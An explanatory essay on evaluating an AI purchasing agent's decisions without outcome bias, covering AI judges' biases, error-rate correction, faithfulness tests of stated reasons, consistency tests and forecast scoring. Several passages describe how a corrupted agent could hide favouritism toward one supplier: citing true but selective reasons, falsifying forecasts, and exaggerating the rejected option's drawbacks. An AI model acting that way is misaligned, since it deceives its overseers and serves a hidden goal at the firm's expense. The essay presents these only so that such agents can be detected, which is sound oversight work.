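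Only 44 of the 2023 participants thought the outcome shouldn't count. Their ratings still differed by 0.75 depending on the outcome (*d* = 0.64), though with so few people the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, so a firm can't assume its reviewers agree that luck should be ignored.

The bias also appears in the panel of more than 2,000 people described in *Twin-2K-500* (2025). They rated the physician's decision 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. The materials appear to pair the success with an 8% risk of death and the failure with a 2% risk. If so, people gave the higher rating to the riskier decision.

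Baron and Hershey accept that results are fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't. A reviewer who knows only that an order cost 50% too much has some reason to suspect a bad choice. But if the firm already tests its agent's prices statistically, a reviewer who also marks the agent down for high prices counts the same luck twice.

Outcome bias does the most harm when a bad decision usually turns out well, such as when an agent saves money by cancelling a backup supplier the firm will rarely need.

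### Hiding the result

Knowing the result also makes it seem more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. This can add to outcome bias: a reviewer may blame an agent for a late delivery and also believe that anyone could have foreseen the strike that caused it. *Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, reports that the two biases independently affect how people evaluate decisions, so correcting one would not necessarily correct the other.

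Telling people to ignore the result may not help. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment about a city that took no precautions against a flood. One group learned that the flood had happened and was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias. The instruction made no difference, and 56% of the group found the city negligent. Conklin (2022), however, argues in *I Knew It All Along* that a suitable instruction to jurors can reduce the bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people showed less outcome bias after thinking about the decision-maker's intentions.

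Hiding the result from reviewers is safer, at least at first. *Blinding to circumvent human biases* (Hertwig, 2023) discusses this approach for both human and artificial judges. The manufacturer could give reviewers only the file that its software saved before the purchase, then show them the result after they had rated the choice. A reviewer who then wanted to change the rating would have to name a fact that was available when the agent chose.

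Reviewers who don't see the result can still miss small biases, since each purchase from Supplier A may look defensible on its own.

### Outcome bias in AI models

AI models can share the human bias of judging a decision by its result, even though they have no reputation to protect and can read thousands of files. Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested models on ten medical cases, each designed to trigger a different bias, in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*. Petrova (2025) explains in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that each case had two versions and that the models answered as 500 imaginary clinicians. GPT-4 rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85% of its answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. Because one model wrote all these answers, they are more like one judge's repeated opinion than a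 survey of 500 judges.

Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, found that warning an OpenAI model about such biases reduced its overall bias by only 6.9%, even though its answers became 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often. A firm that read those answers could easily have overestimated how much the warning had helped.

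Later models that reason before answering did better on some biases. In *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, one such model reduced six of the ten biases, but hindsight bias persisted across models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. These models are all older than those a firm would choose in late 2026, so the firm should test its own model.

The firm can test whether results bias a judge by presenting each saved file twice, once with a good result attached and once with a bad one. If the judge approves only the good-result version of 10% of the files and only the bad-result version of 1%, about 105 files would be enough to detect the bias with 80% power.

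Hiding the result from an AI judge can fail if the model already knows it. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that plans trades for September 2008 and uses what it learned about the financial crisis without saying so. The study offers an audit for this problem that costs $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model. Asking the model what it knows is a poor substitute. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) finds that models' claims about their knowledge don't reliably match their actual recall of dated financial facts. The problem mostly disappears for purchases made after the model's training ended, provided that it can't search the web.

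### Style, juries and shared mistakes

AI judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight models on choosing the better of two answers. When the order of the answers was swapped, the smallest model changed its verdict on 32% of the pairs, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, changed its verdict on 14.7%. Adding harmless filler to an answer also swayed the judges, though it swayed the stronger ones less. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a model was more robust to every bias tested when it reasoned before judging.

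*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from plain error in AI judges. A judge makes an error when it can't tell which answer is better, and is biased when an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone or an impressive citation, changes its verdict. The difference matters to a firm because an agent can learn to exploit a bias. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that special training reduced these biases.

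A firm can correct a judge's scores if it knows how often the judge is wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out the arithmetic. Let θ be the share of an agent's decisions that are sound, *q*₁ the chance that the judge approves a sound decision, and *q*₀ the chance that it rejects a bad one. The judge then approves a share

*p* = θ · *q*₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − *q*₀)

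of all decisions. If people check a sample to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀, the firm can solve for the true share:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

This correction can mislead a firm that measures the judge's errors on one agent and applies them to another. Suppose Agent 2 makes more bad decisions than Agent 1 but defends them better:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are sound | 90% | 80% |
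| Sound decisions that the judge approves | 95% | 95% |
| Bad decisions that the judge approves | 40% | 70% |
| All decisions that the judge approves | 89.5% | 90% |
| Corrected estimate, using Agent 1's error rates | 90% | 91% |

The worse agent still ranks higher after the correction. Fiedler found a similar reversal when comparing two real models on test questions, where the corrected estimate ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The firm can avoid this by having people check a separate sample for each agent.

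Adding judges helps less than it seems because they tend to make the same mistakes. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 94% of the time. But Yang and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 between the errors of repeated votes from the MiniMax models, and above 0.9 for the Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.7, the majority would be right only about 81% of the time. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

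### Why a good reason proves little

A purchasing agent usually gives a reason for its choice. Suppose a reviewer finds the reason convincing for 95% of a sound agent's purchases and 90% of a corrupted agent's. If the reviewer starts at even odds, a convincing reason raises the probability that the agent is sound from 50% to only 51%. An unconvincing reason is stronger evidence, because it raises the probability that the agent is corrupted from 50% to 67%.

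Corrupted agents can do this well without lying. If Supplier A delivers fastest, B is cheapest and C has the best warranty, an agent that favors A can truthfully cite its speed. If A happens to be cheapest next week, the agent can cite the price. (The explanation that AXA Rosenberg gave its client, market volatility, was also plausible.)

Fluent explanations can lead an AI judge to rank worse decisions above better ones. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), an AI judge ranked the system that made the worst decisions highest. That system recommended too many interventions, in the long, confident prose that such judges tend to reward. The study measured decision quality against a computed ideal, not real outcomes, and the result needs further tests before anyone generalizes it, according to the paper.

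A firm can make better use of a stated reason by testing whether it affected the choice. Napitu and McClure (2026) did this with medical advice from three commercial models, checking whether a model's written reasoning influenced its answer. If the purchasing agent says it chose Supplier A for next-day delivery, the firm can rerun the order with A's delivery time changed to a week. If the agent still picks A and now cites the warranty, speed was probably not the real reason.

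### Checking whether choices are consistent

Comparing choices across many cases is also the basis of a method that needs neither results nor a list of right answers. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, starts from a common standard in decision theory. A decision-maker should give each possible consequence a probability and a value (its utility), and choose the option with the highest average utility. Real decision-makers do this imperfectly, so Helzner measures how closely their choices follow the standard. The chance of choosing option *j* follows the formula that Allouah and colleagues used for shopping agents, with one added parameter, α:

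exp(α · *Uⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(α · *Uₖ*),

where *U* is the option's expected utility according to the decision-maker's own beliefs and values. This formula is called a softmax. The sensitivity parameter α measures how strongly choices respond to differences in expected utility. If α is zero, the choices are random, and as α grows, the decision-maker picks the best option almost every time.

Suppose a sound purchasing agent cares only about price, and α is 0.02 when utility is in dollars. If one option is $100 cheaper, the agent is then exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to choose it as the other. A second agent has the same α but treats buying from Supplier A as worth an extra $100.

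| Supplier A's quote compared with B's | Sound agent picks A | Biased agent picks A |
|---|---|---|
| $100 lower | 88% | 98% |
| Equal | 50% | 88% |
| $100 higher | 12% | 50% |
| $200 higher | 2% | 12% |

The two agents respond to price with equal consistency, so both get a sensitivity of 0.02, even though the biased agent pursues the wrong goal. Helzner acknowledges that an agent with different beliefs and values can be fully consistent and still disagree with the right answer.

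The firm may struggle to detect the wrong goal by estimating the agent's beliefs and values from its choices. In Helzner's simulations, realistic amounts of data gave good estimates of α but poor estimates of beliefs and values, because different combinations of the two lead to the same choices. For example, an agent that exaggerates the chance of a late delivery buys much like one that especially dislikes delays. Adding choices with known probabilities should in principle reveal the values, but it narrowed the estimates by less than 1%.

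If the firm puts its own values into the formula instead, the bias is easy to see. In the example, 12 choices between equal quotes would distinguish the biased agent from one with no preference, with more than 80% power. But the firm then has to decide what a faster delivery or a longer warranty is worth to it, so this is no longer a test of consistency alone.

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model handled insurance claims and chose among gambles on urns whose mix of colored balls was partly unknown. Helzner varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and checked whether α changed with it. He found evidence of such an effect in two of the four combinations of model and task. This is a useful first demonstration, but it doesn't show that the method could detect a slight corruption. Helzner describes the test as an illustration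 and doesn't use it to rank the models.

A consistency test is better for finding errors and outside influence. An agent whose choices depend on the order of the quotes or the wording of the request will seem less sensitive to what the options are worth.

### Scoring forecasts made before the purchase

A firm can also ask its agent to record forecasts before it acts, such as the probability that each supplier will deliver late. The Brier score measures their accuracy as the average of

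(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the agent gives Supplier A a 10% chance of delivering late on each of ten orders, and three arrive late. The seven on-time orders score 0.01 each and the three late ones score 0.81 each, for an average of 0.25. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09 on each of the seven and 0.49 on each of the three, for an average of 0.21. In the long run, forecasting the true probability gives the lowest and therefore best average score, so deliberately raising or lowering a forecast gives the agent no advantage.

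The Brier score is useful for comparing forecasters, but counting late deliveries can expose a specific false forecast sooner. Six or more of 25 orders will be late only about 3% of the time if the true chance of a late delivery is 10%, but 81% of the time if it is 30%. If the true chance is 30%, comparing Brier scores would take about 165 orders to show with 80% power that a 30% forecast was better than a 10% forecast.

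Good forecasts don't prove that an agent has the right goal. An agent might correctly predict that Supplier A will cost $10,150 in total and B $10,050, and buy from A anyway. The firm can catch this immediately by comparing the choice with the forecasts. A corrupted agent would have to falsify its forecasts to justify the purchase, for example by predicting that A will cost 1% less than it will. If final costs typically vary by 3% around an honest forecast, the firm could detect the false forecasts after about 71 orders from A.

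The agent can also justify its choice by exaggerating the drawbacks of the option it rejects. If it always predicts that B will deliver late and never buys from B, nobody will find out whether the prediction was true. The firm needs to send some orders to B at random to test these predictions.

Software should also save each forecast with a timestamp, because a forecast is worthless as evidence if the agent already had access to the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) checked an AI forecasting system's web searches for information about what happened after the forecast date. About 1.65% of the search results contained some, but removing suspect forecasts did not materially change the Brier score, a measure of forecast error.

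### How courts judge directors and trustees

In some areas of law, courts judging a decision that turned out badly deliberately look more at conduct than at results. Under the business judgment rule, US courts presume that company directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision would serve the company. Shareholders who sue over a loss must first rebut this presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross carelessness in how the directors decided. If they can't, the court generally won't ask whether the decision was wise.

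A good result doesn't excuse bad conduct. In 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in approving a sale of the company. The price was well above the market price of the shares, but the directors had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the contract.

Trustees, who invest money for other people, have a stricter duty, but courts treat luck similarly. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which most US states have adopted in some form, courts judge a trustee by the circumstances at the time of the decision, "not by hindsight". They also look at the portfolio as a whole, so a single losing investment doesn't show that the trustee was careless.

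The main economic reason for protecting directors is that shareholders want them to take sensible risks. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of gaining $10 million and a 40% chance of losing $8 million. It is worth $2.8 million on average, but directors who had to pay for losses themselves would turn it down. Judges are also not business experts, and they often see a decision years later, when the pressures and uncertainties the directors faced are hard to reconstruct. The research on hindsight supports the rule's design, because asking judges about conflicts and preparation is probably more reliable than telling them to forget the loss.

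Critics object that the rule protects careless directors at shareholders' expense. Since 1986, Delaware has also let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, which weakens the rule's main check on how they decide. Critics also argue that judging conduct rewards paperwork, since directors can make the file look thorough by hiring advisers to approve a deal they have already chosen. And because shareholders rarely sue over a profit, courts seldom examine reckless decisions that happen to make money.

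The paperwork objection is even stronger for AI agents, which can thoroughly document any purchase in seconds. The presumption of good faith also suits them poorly, because a court can find out whether a director owns shares in Supplier A but can't look up an agent's goals. The trustees' rule of looking at the whole portfolio applies better to agents, because favoritism may show only in the pattern of their orders.
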